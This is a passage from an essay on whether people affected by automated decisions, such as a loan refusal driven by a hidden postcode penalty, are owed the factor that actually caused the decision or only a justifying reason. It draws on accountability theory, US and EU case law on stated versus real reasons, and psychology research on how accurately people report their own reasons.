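People who check a model's outputs also need help. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates. Recruiters whose AI system was right 85 per cent of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75 per cent of the time, and put in less effort. In experiments, explanations that list the important inputs have hardly improved people's decisions, though explanations designed for a particular task have sometimes helped. But a justification unconnected with the output could make checking worse. A loan officer who saw a ratio of 40 and a limit of 38 would find nothing wrong, even if the ratio had played no part in the output.

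To correct an error, people therefore need to know which factor actually caused the decision. They also need some view of what should count before they can call the 40-point deduction a mistake, but the debt policy does not help them find the deduction.

### Contesting the decision

Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several service jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to do with this evidence. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer used it to judge her trustworthiness, or that credit scores are a doubtful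 measure of trustworthiness.

Vredenburgh therefore thinks accountability requires knowing the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, but usually not the decision-maker's own motivating reasons for a particular decision. In the Robodebt case, people who knew that the system averaged incomes could see, without finding out what any official was thinking, that it credited seasonal workers with earnings in periods when they had none.

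This does not support the lender, even though it cited a rule and could add good reasons for it. Averaging was the rule that Robodebt actually applied, whereas the lender's formula has no limit at 38. Vredenburgh also requires explanations to be true, because people who rely on false ones may fail to hold anyone to account. For complex models, she would accept simpler rules that are only approximately true. That is too lenient here, because a rule can match the lender's network on most applicants and still leave out the postcode.

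To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know that the lender used her postcode, and why. If the lender replies that people in the flagged area often fail to repay, she can ask for the figures. She also needs someone to hear her objection. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactual explanations would serve this purpose better with more procedural support.

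Buijsman suggests leaving the contestable decisions to people. He describes a health insurer whose model automatically pays the claims it scores highly. An employee decides the rest without help from the model, so everyone whose claim fails can ask a person why. Suppose the lender did the same. The applicant's neighbour outside the flagged area would get a loan automatically, while a loan officer would decide the applicant's case and might refuse her because of her debts. Debt would be the officer's actual reason, but the postcode would still explain why an officer decided her case and not her neighbour's. She would need to be able to contest the sorting as well as the refusal.

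### Getting a different result next time

The applicant spends 40 per cent of her 40,000 income, or 16,000 a year, on debt payments. If she trusted the letter, she might cut these payments by 800 to bring her ratio down to 38 per cent, apply again and be refused again. Because her postcode is flagged, she would have to cut them by 4,000 to qualify. A justification that did not produce the decision could therefore cost her money.

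People can plan around a lender's rule if they know it, even if the rule is a bad one. Vredenburgh thinks they need the rules and general facts about causes, such as what helps borrowers repay, but not the causal history of one decision. She hopes that people will then improve what the decision-maker cares about and not just their score. But the applicant could not learn from facts about repayment that her ratio must fall to 30 when her neighbour's could be as high as 43. She needs to know which factors actually affected the decision and how much they count, though the lender may still have to choose which possible change to report.

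### Detecting discrimination

Buijsman also discusses the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that people can find bias in a model without an explanation, by looking at how its outcomes are distributed. This works when a system plainly treats one group worse, but a system can also treat groups unequally and still produce equal outcomes. Among applicants with an income of 40, suppose half of those in the flagged area have ratios of 30 or less, and half of those elsewhere have ratios of 43 or less. The lender would approve half of each group, even though it held people in the flagged area to a much stricter standard.

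An investigator could discover that a lender's decisions depended on postcode by comparing people with the same income and debts but different postcodes. This comparison looks for the actual cause of the decisions, which the lender's debt policy would not reveal. If the investigator found that postcode mattered, the lender might still try to justify using it, but the justification would answer the charge, not help detect the problem.

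### Assigning blame

Blame also depends on why people put the postcode into the formula. Once the forum knows that the postcode affected the decision, it knows which choice to investigate, but it must still find out those people's actual reasons for making it.

Explanations might lead people to blame the wrong party for a decision. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that people blame agents partly for the reasons they act on. A system that explains its decisions may look like such an agent, so people may blame it instead of its designers. They may also blame the person affected, because an explanation of what she could have done differently gives the impression that she was in control. A company could use such explanations to encourage both mistakes.

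In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, three of the same researchers (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) then tested part of this argument in three experiments with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, 209 people read that a company's AI system had rejected a job applicant called Taylor. The system gave no explanation, listed her lack of experience as the reason, or listed her being a woman as the reason. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the company deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

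Citing her experience had no detectable effect on blame, while citing her gender increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the system. In the second experiment, 406 people read about a hospital system that classed a woman with symptoms of a heart attack as non-critical. A sexist explanation again increased blame for the developer, while blame for the hospital depended more on whether the patient died.

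These results count against the fear that a machine will draw blame away from people just by explaining itself. But the researchers chose sample sizes to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed small ones. They also did not ask how much Taylor was to blame, and the participants had no reason to doubt the explanations. The blame participants assigned depended on the reason they read, so a lender that cites debt will probably attract less blame than one that admits to using the postcode.

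### Restraining the decider in advance

A duty to give reasons can affect a decision before anyone asks for them. According to Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, decision-makers who expect to explain themselves take more care and prefer decisions they can defend. Jurors do not have to give reasons, but the law restrains them by having them deliberate together instead.

Requiring only a justification would provide some restraint. On a quiet Saturday, Ines might have given Paul the day off because she could think of no respectable reason to refuse. On the busy Saturday, she could cite the rota, so the requirement would not have made her hesitate. She would hesitate to act on the grudge only if she expected questions about it.

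Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think this function is largely lost when a machine decides, because a machine does not worry about how people will judge its decisions. But the people who choose its inputs do worry about this. An employee who expected to have to disclose and defend the 40-point deduction might leave it out, but she would have no such incentive if she expected only to cite the debt policy. Full restraint therefore requires disclosing the factor that actually affected the decision and justifying its use.

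Explanations can also affect people who decide with a model's help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions alone, with AI assistance, and with AI assistance plus explanations about fairness. The explanations, which the researchers had simulated with a random number generator, still led to fairer decisions. An improvement in people's decisions is therefore not evidence that an explanation was accurate.

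### Guiding later cases

A stated reason usually applies to more than one decision. If the lender cites a debt limit of 38, other applicants can reasonably infer how it will treat them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues count this kind of guidance as one function of reasons, and add that a reason can bind the institution that gives it.

Here a justification that did not produce the decision may be enough, if the decider follows it from then on. Suppose the lender deleted the postcode from its system and applied the limit of 38 to everyone. Its letter would then guide later applicants correctly, even though it misdescribed the original refusal. Ines could likewise cite the rota and feel obliged to follow it next time. But writing the letter does not change the lender's formula, and unless someone changes it, the letter will mislead later applicants from the flagged area.

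### Showing respect

Giving a person reasons for a decision that affects her can show respect even if she has no right of appeal, because it treats her as capable of judging them. A justification can do this without describing the cause. The lender might write that, whatever produced her score, its policy permits refusal at her level of debt. This would be respectful if the lender did not know about the postcode and admitted that. If it knew and kept quiet, it would be trying to prevent an objection instead of answering her.

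Whether people *feel* justly treated is a separate question. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied this with fictional decisions about loans, promotions, insurance and other matters. They compared four styles of explanation:

- how strongly each input had counted,
- how much an input would have to change to alter the result,
- a similar past case, and
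- statistics about people in the same demographic groups.

In the case-based style, for example, an insurer told a driver that a past customer much like her later had an accident.

They first interviewed 19 people in a laboratory. One participant objected to a statistical explanation in the words of the title, and others wanted explanations they could act on. Then 325 people took part online, each seeing either one style of explanation or none. Style generally made no significant difference to how just the decisions seemed, except in judgements of whether the loan process was fair and whether the factors were appropriate. In another study, 65 people saw the same person refused by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. In this study, style affected their judgements of the process and the factors, and in the loan cases also whether they thought the person deserved the result.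 Explanations citing a similar case were judged worst, most consistently in comparison with those that described what would have to change for a different decision.

The style of an explanation may therefore matter mainly to people who can compare several. However, the decisions did not affect the participants personally, and the samples were not representative. Binns and colleagues did not use explanations from real models, so their results cannot show whether people prefer accurate ones. Later work has not answered this question. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports an earlier finding that explanations make automated decisions seem almost as fair as human ones, or at least narrow the gap. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes that people judge fairness mainly by their own understanding of how a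 system works. If so, the applicant might think the refusal is fair because she has misunderstood it.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider this a serious danger. They think machine explanations are good at strengthening an institution's authority but poor at the other functions of reasons, so people may come to trust a system that does not deserve their trust. The lender's letter could persuade the applicant to accept the refusal, but her acceptance would not show that the lender had respected her.

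### The purposes compared

| Purpose | What is needed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | Operative factor | Someone has to find and change what went wrong |
| Contesting a decision | Both | The applicant must know what counted against her and why the lender thinks it should |
| Getting a different result | Operative factor | Meeting a standard that the lender does not use will not help |
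| Detecting discrimination | Operative factor | A defensible result can conceal unequal treatment |
| Assigning blame | Operative factor | It leads to the people responsible, whose own reasons the forum must then examine |
| Restraining the decider | Both | A duty only to justify leaves her free to act on bad reasons when good ones are available |
| Guiding later cases | Justifying reason | It can guide people if the decider follows it from then on |
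| Showing respect | Justifying reason | It gives the applicant something to judge, provided the lender does not pass it off as the cause or hide what it knows |

### If people rank the purposes differently

Someone could object that this only postpones the dispute, because the table does not determine whose purpose should come first. The applicant may care most about getting a loan, a regulator about discrimination, and the lender about having people accept its decisions. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, find a similar division in law. Due process and respect matter to the person affected, better decisions to the decider, and authority to the wider system.

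But the lender can't choose which purposes its letter has to serve, because on Bovens's definition of accountability, the forum asks the questions. The ranking also matters less than the objection implies, because six of the eight purposes require the operative factor. The letter would be enough only for someone who cared just about guidance and respect, and even for that person, the lender would have to change its formula and be honest about the postcode.

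People also do not always need to agree on a ranking, because the lender can give them different accounts. It could show a regulator the whole formula and tell the applicant how each factor affected her score. Cost is a harder problem. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by the research group MINT (2025). Vredenburgh likewise defends a right to explanation only where its costs are tolerable. People can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a small lender should have to pay for an investigation of a complex model, but the lender's debt policy could not replace the investigation's findings.

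Some purposes also conflict. If the lender published the 40-point deduction, residents of the flagged area could contest it, but some might instead apply using a relative's address to avoid it. In lending and employment, legislators and courts have already decided in some cases whether openness is worth such risks.

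## When the law asks for actual reasons and when it does not

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone a loan must tell the applicant which factors it actually scored. A police officer who suspects a driver of carrying drugs may lawfully stop the car for a broken tail light, provided the light really is broken. Courts enforce both rules, and it is not obvious why the law asks for the actual reasons only in the first case.

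### Government agencies and the grounds they gave

The leading American case on agencies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise a utility company, the company's managers bought some of its preferred shares. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The SEC found no fraud, but it made the managers give up these shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest, while other shareholders could convert theirs into new stock.

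The SEC said it was only applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that courts had laid down no such ban. The SEC's lawyers then offered a better argument, that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule for the managers who control them. The Court agreed that the SEC had the power to adopt such a rule, but would not uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on its experience when it made the order.

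The Court's main concern was who gets to decide. Congress had asked the SEC, not the courts, to judge what was fair to investors, and a court that upheld the order on a ground the SEC had never adopted would be making that judgement itself. By contrast, an appeal court may uphold a trial court's correct result despite a wrong reason, because the appeal court could have supplied the right one. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the SEC's grounds were clear enough and that the Court was only making it use more words. He turned out to be partly right, since the SEC rewrote its reasoning and reached the same result, and the managers lost when the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1947 as *SEC v. Chenery Corp*.

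*Chenery* holds an agency to the reasons it gave at the time and excludes a post-hoc rationale, however sound. It does not go as far as establishing that people are owed the actual reasons. The Court compared the order with the SEC's written opinion and did not ask what had moved the commissioners. If one of them had voted out of personal dislike for the managers, this test would not have revealed it.

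A court may even refuse to accept what a decision-maker says was its actual reason. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a man who had moved from Greece applied for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his story and got no reply. It then sent him a letter refusing his application on the ground that he had made himself homeless intentionally. When he challenged the refusal, the council said in a sworn statement that its true reasons were not those in the letter, and that he had accommodation available in Greece. The English Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its reasons and quashed the decision.

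According to *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013), courts reviewing public decisions rarely hear witnesses, so the authority's version of the facts usually prevails. In return, the courts hold the authority to its formal record, because a later account may only be what the official wishes he had said. Without questioning the official, a court has little chance of telling whether that account reveals his actual reasons or just excuses the decision.

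The English rule allows an authority to expand on its reasons as long as it doesn't replace them. Solicitors Journal's *Loud and clear* reports a dispute over a licence for a sexual entertainment venue in which the judge let the council rely on expanded reasons. An authority can also make the decision again. The UK Human Rights Blog describes a council that retook a planning decision while the first was under appeal. This time the council accepted that the development did not fit its policy but found it justified anyway, and the second decision stood.

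### The census question

The U.S. Supreme Court (2019) went further in *Department of Commerce v. New York* and asked whether the reason an official gave for a decision was his real one. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

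More than 12,000 pages of internal documents suggested otherwise. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing showed that he was then thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Staff first tried to get a request from two offices that had nothing to do with enforcing the Act. Ross then contacted the Attorney General himself, and Commerce officials helped draft the letter in which the Department of Justice asked for the data. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Department of Justice declined.

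The Court held that asking about citizenship was within Ross's discretion and that his explanation was otherwise reasonable. But it sent the decision back because the only reason he had given "seems to have been contrived". The Court said that agencies must explain themselves so that courts and the public can examine their genuine reasons, and that accepting invented ones would defeat this purpose.

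The Court kept this exception narrow. Judges should normally look only at the explanation an agency gave at the time and the documents it had then, because questioning officials about their motives intrudes on another branch of government. They need strong evidence of bad faith to go further. An agency may also leave some of its reasons unstated, including political ones. So Ross's explanation could have survived even if he had also hoped for a political advantage, provided that voting rights had played a real part in his decision.

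Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an adequate explanation was sincere. He feared that opponents of almost any policy could now accuse officials of pretext and demand their files. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back* (2019), Justice Samuel Alito thought courts should not ask whether the stated reasons were the real ones. The Court left Ross free to try again with a better explanation, as the SEC had done. The government soon dropped the citizenship question instead, which the Congressional Research Service (2019) expected to end the remaining lawsuits.

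### A ground for dismissal that the employer discovered later

Employment law shows most clearly why a good reason may fail to excuse a decision. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), a newspaper dismissed Christine McKennon, a 62-year-old secretary who had worked there for about 30 years. The newspaper said it was cutting costs, but she thought the reason was her age and sued. While giving evidence, she admitted that she had copied confidential financial documents and taken them home for protection because she feared losing her job. The newspaper then sent her a second dismissal letter, saying it would have dismissed her at once if it had known about the copying.

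Two lower courts rejected her claim because the copying justified her dismissal. The Supreme Court assumed that it did, and that age had been the newspaper's only reason for dismissing her, but unanimously allowed her claim to continue. The Court reasoned that the newspaper, which discovered the copying only after dismissing her, "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have", and that federal law prohibited dismissing her because of her age.

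The discovery affected what she could recover. The Supreme Court held that, as a general rule, someone in her position should not get her job back or receive pay for the future. Her lost pay should normally cover only the period from the dismissal to the day the employer found out about the misconduct. The employer must also prove that it would actually have dismissed her for the misconduct alone, not just that a reasonable employer might have done so.

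The result can differ if the employer had a lawful reason and acted on it at the time. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher partly because he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, and partly because of other incidents, including obscene gestures at pupils. The Constitution protected the call to the radio station, but the teacher could not win if the board would have let him go for the other incidents anyway. As *McKennon* explains, both motives played a part in the decision, and courts did not need to separate them if the lawful one was enough on its own.

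Suppose a law forbade managers to punish waiters for criticising them. Ines's refusal would fall between the two cases. Unlike the newspaper, which did not know about the documents, she could have checked the rota before she answered Paul. But she was not thinking about the rota, so she could not claim mixed motives.

### Police officers and legislatures

In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes drugs officers in Washington, D.C., became suspicious of two young men in a truck that had waited at a junction for more than 20 seconds. When the officers turned their car round, the truck turned without signalling and sped off. The officers stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in Michael Whren's hands. Whren argued that the officers had used the traffic offences as an excuse to look for drugs. Local police rules even barred plainclothes officers in unmarked cars from making ordinary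 traffic stops.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the stop. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Court held that stopping a driver is ordinarily reasonable if the officer has probable cause to believe he has broken a traffic law. The officer's motives don't affect whether the stop is reasonable. The Court added that if police chose whom to stop by race, the driver could challenge the stop under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection instead.

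The Court applied this rule to arrests in *Devenpeck v. Alford* (2004). Police in Washington State stopped Jerome Alford, suspecting that he had been impersonating an officer. They then noticed that he was recording them and arrested him for that, although recording them was not a crime. The Court held that the arrest could still be lawful if the facts the officers knew gave them probable cause to arrest him for another offence. It rejected a lower court's rule that the other offence had to be closely related to the one the officer named. The Court thought that rule would lead officers to stop telling people why they were being arrested.

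Both cases allow a justification to replace the officers' actual reason, but only if it rests on what they knew at the time. Evidence found after an arrest cannot create probable cause for it, just as evidence found after McKennon's firing could not justify the firing.

Legislatures have even more freedom. *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) concerned a federal law that required cable television operators to get a local franchise. Operators who used a satellite dish to serve several buildings were exempt if the buildings had a common owner or manager and the cables did not cross public land. Operators serving separately owned buildings challenged the distinction as arbitrary. The Supreme Court upheld it because Congress might have thought that common ownership usually meant a small system, where regulation would cost more than it was worth, or that an operator with a dish on one building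 could gain a monopoly over neighbouring buildings.

Congress did not need to have thought of either reason. The Court never requires a legislature to state its reasons for a law, and it upholds a law like this one if anyone can imagine a rational basis for it. The challengers had to rule out every such basis. The Court wanted to avoid second-guessing elected representatives, and trusted voters to correct unwise laws eventually. So a lawyer may defend such a law with the kind of after-the-fact reason that the Court had refused to accept from the SEC.

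When a law treats people differently on certain grounds, such as sex, the state must defend it with its actual reasons. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), Virginia argued that its men-only military college added variety to the state's higher education. The Supreme Court held that a justification for treating the sexes differently must be genuine, not invented for the lawsuit. It found no evidence that Virginia had kept women out for that reason.

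### What the lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people refused credit by an American lender to a statement of specific reasons. According to the Federal Reserve's official commentary on the regulation that applies the Act, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason for the refusal, even a factor whose connection with creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful.

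The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had not lived at her address long enough. The applicant learns which factor counted but receives no justification for using it, which is nearly the reverse of what Babic and colleagues recommend.

Suppose the lender in the loan case is American. To choose which factors to disclose, it may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results. As before, the average applicant has an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 30, and 20 per cent of applicants live in the flagged area. Suppose the people who only just passed have an average income of 40 and debt ratio of 39, and 20 per cent of them also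 live in the flagged area. Their average score is 600 + 80 − 117 − 8 = 555.

| Factor | Points below the average applicant | Points below people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 32 | 32 |
| Debt ratio | 30 | 3 |
| Income | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 82 | 35 |

The postcode comes first in both columns, so a letter that mentions only debt breaks the rule. The lender may also list debt if it used the first comparison, but it cannot say that it refused her because her ratio was above 38, since the formula did not score that limit.

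Lenders can still influence which reason counts as the principal one by choosing the comparison group. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who barely passed lived in the flagged area, and that their average income was 40 and their average debt ratio 31. Their average score would also be 555, but the applicant would be 27 points behind them on debt and only 8 on postcode. The lender could then argue that debt was the principal reason, even though she would have got the loan at another address. The rule would protect her better if it also required lenders to disclose any single factor that would have changed the result.

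The commentary has a sensible rule for lenders that combine a score with human judgement. If the score neither passes nor fails an applicant and a loan officer then refuses her, the lender must give reasons from both stages. If the officer was concerned about her debts, for example, the lender would have to report both that concern and what kept her from automatic approval.

The comparison is harder for a neural network, because the network does not award separate points for each factor. The lender might use SHAP to divide up the score, but it would then have to choose a baseline and decide whether to explain the score or the refusal. This difficulty would not excuse guessing, because the CFPB (2025), the American consumer finance regulator, said in its guidance on artificial intelligence that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. If a lender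 cut someone's credit limit because of what she had bought, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The guidance also warned lenders against simply picking the nearest items from a checklist of sample reasons. The clerk did much the same thing by searching the debt policy for a clause that seemed to fit. The lenders' duty comes from the regulation, so it would remain even if the regulator withdrew the guidance. The commentary makes no exception for complex models.

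### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice also requires an account of what a system actually did. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

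The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. She also had to be able to understand it, so neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the agency thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her right to know against the agency's interest in secrecy.

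A European lender therefore could not explain its decision to the applicant by citing a debt policy that its formula did not apply. It might satisfy the Court by telling her that she would have got the loan if she had lived outside the flagged area. But the judgment would not give her a right to a justification for the use of her postcode. The judgment also does not settle how closely a surrogate explanation must match a model before it describes the principles "actually applied". A surrogate rule that omits the postcode for brevity seems hard to defend.

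Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people seriously affected by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems, including most credit-scoring systems. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This covers many decisions in which a person makes the final choice, whereas the right in the Austrian case concerns automated decisions. A manager like Herbert, who rejects a candidate on a hiring system's recommendation, would have to explain what part the recommendation played. But the article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and it does not define the "main elements" of a decision.

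Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has since moved the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so an applicant might argue that she already has the right, but relying on the privacy law would be safer until December 2027.

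### Three possible principles

The law does not always require the fullest account from the people with the most power over others. Police officers can use force, and most are unelected, yet an officer may rely on a reason that did not move him, while a private lender may not. The contrast between an agency and Congress does fit the pattern if we add that voters can remove members of Congress but do not elect the members of the SEC.

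The difficulty of proving motives explains more, but not everything. Hundreds of legislators may vote for a law for hundreds of reasons, and only the officer may know why he picked out a particular truck, whereas an agency keeps files and a lender can inspect its formula. But courts investigate employers' motives all the time, and these are no easier to prove than a police officer's. In *Ermakov* the council volunteered its supposedly true reasons and the court refused to hear them. In *Devenpeck* everyone knew what the officers had arrested Alford for. The Supreme Court also said in *Whren* that its earlier decisions rested less on the difficulty of proving an officer's intent than on its view that the Fourth Amendment permits some actions in some circumstances whatever the officer intends.

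Courts might instead be more willing to question reasons when the remedy is less disruptive. When a court sends a decision back to an agency, the agency loses some time but may reach the same result for better reasons. If a court finds a police stop unlawful, a guilty defendant may go free, and if it strikes down a statute, only the legislature can replace it. But Alford and McKennon both sued for money, and the actual reason mattered only in McKennon's case. Virginia had to give genuine reasons even though it stood to lose a policy it had followed for more than a century.

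What each rule prohibits explains some of the differences between these cases. The law that protected McKennon prohibits acting on a particular ground, so a court has to find out whether the employer acted on it. The Fourth Amendment, as the Supreme Court reads it, requires probable cause to exist, and a court can check this without knowing the officer's motive. A traffic stop can therefore be lawful under the Fourth Amendment but violate equal protection if the officer chose the driver by race. This does not explain *Chenery*, where the SEC had not acted on any forbidden ground, or why a lender must disclose a reason as innocent as the age of a car. The rule in *Chenery* keeps an agency responsible for its own judgement, and the disclosure rule gives a borrower a chance to find out what counted against her.

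The three principles disagree about the police but agree about the lender. The applicant cannot vote the lender out of office. The lender can find out whether the postcode mattered by changing only that entry and running the model again, which nobody can do with a police officer. If its letter to the applicant is wrong, it can send her a corrected one.

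## How well people know their own reasons

Nobody can rerun a traffic stop with a different driver, so anyone who wants to know why a police officer stopped a car usually has to ask him. His answer may be honest but wrong. Psychologists have described many cases in which people sincerely gave reasons that had not influenced their decisions. Some philosophers conclude that critics of black-box models demand better explanations from machines than people can provide.

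### The equal-opacity argument

The best-known version comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People often do not know what led them to a decision, and they easily invent reasons afterwards.
2. We accept such reasons anyway, even from officials who decide serious matters.
3. The standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.
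4. So we should accept reasons of the same kind from machines, without asking how they work inside.

Uwe Peters calls this reasoning the equal opacity argument and rejects it in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022). Zerilli and colleagues apply it to lending, among other things. They quote a researcher who thinks a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one, though presumably few loan officers would give the applicant's grooming as their reason. They allow one exception, which is that a stricter standard for machines would probably be fair if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

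Buckner (2021), in *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, also thinks we exaggerate how well people know themselves and then fault machines for falling short. He gives the example of patients whose surgeons disconnected their brain hemispheres, often to control seizures. If only the right hemisphere receives an instruction to walk, the patient gets up. The left hemisphere, which largely controls speech, never received the instruction, but the patient may explain that he wanted to fetch a Coke from the kitchen. Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people, and claims only that comparisons between them should be fair.

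People seem to judge decisions by humans and machines differently. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Equal opacity may justify treating people and machines equally, but it does not follow that we treat people correctly now. The first premise also depends on how often people are wrong about their reasons, and which kinds of reason they get wrong.

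### Four identical pairs of stockings

The classic evidence comes from "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The shoppers favoured pairs further to the right. From left to right, the pairs attracted 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices, whereas each would be expected to attract 25 per cent if position made no difference. The shoppers explained their choices by the knit or the sheerness of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

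Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often work out what would plausibly lead someone to such a choice, as an outsider would, instead of looking inward. In another 1977 study, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having students read a woman's job application and judge her. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The students' reports of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of other students who had not read the file. Both groups were mostly wrong about the actual effects, though they rightly said that her academic record had affected judgments of her intelligence.

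Critics soon replied that the test was unfair. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that researchers could see a factor's effect only by comparing groups, while each participant saw just one version of the file. Someone who read about the spilled coffee could not know how they would have judged the same woman without it. Smith and Miller also thought the theory was hard to refute, because Nisbett and Wilson could explain any accurate report as a lucky guess. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report fairly well on what they were attending to if asked during the task or just afterwards.

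Ben Newell and David Shanks developed another objection in a 2014 review, that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. Suppose a shopper moved from left to right, and the last pair seemed a little softer to her than the others. Its softness would then be her operative reason, even if the pair was in fact no softer. Position would be part of the causal explanation, like Ines's bad night before she refused Paul his day off. The shopper would be right to deny that she chose the stockings for their position.

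More recent work also presents introspection more favourably. In "Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes", Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) had people choose repeatedly between options that differed in several attributes. They estimated from the choices how much each attribute had counted and compared the estimates with people's own reports, which were on the whole fairly accurate. The attributes were visible, however, and participants knew that they were weighing them. For the loan applicant, an officer who misjudged how heavily she counted income would be less worrying than one who did not know that she was counting the postcode.

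### Reasons for choices people did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be correct. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of these swaps. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. The researchers found no clear difference in detail, emotion or confidence between such explanations and those for genuine choices.

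Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral opinions in 2012. They secretly reversed two statements on a questionnaire after people had answered it, and 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in 2013 and added a condition in which a trained interviewer first helped participants describe carefully how they had chosen. These participants noticed the swap 80 per cent of the time. A forum may therefore get a more accurate account by questioning someone patiently than by asking once for a reason.

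Peters notes that the experiment with faces shows only that participants failed to notice the swap. Nobody asked them to explain their actual choice, so the results cannot show how often people explain their actual choices incorrectly. The results do show that the fluency and confidence of an explanation are poor evidence that it is true.

### Choosing a police chief

Choosing between faces or stockings is very different from making a decision that one must answer for. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied something closer to such a decision in "Constructed Criteria" (2005). In their first experiment, participants assessed a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise, meaning tough, fit and used to rough neighbourhoods. The other was well educated and had administrative experience. The man was the streetwise candidate for some participants and the educated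 one for others.

The participants judged an educated woman to be as educated as an educated man. But they rated education as more important for a police chief when the man had it than when he lacked it, and they did not shift their standards to help the woman. For a post as professor of women's studies, the bias favoured the female candidate. Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley found a similar pattern in 2004 with a job in the construction industry. About three-quarters of their male participants preferred the more educated candidate when that candidate was the man, but fewer than half did when it was the woman.

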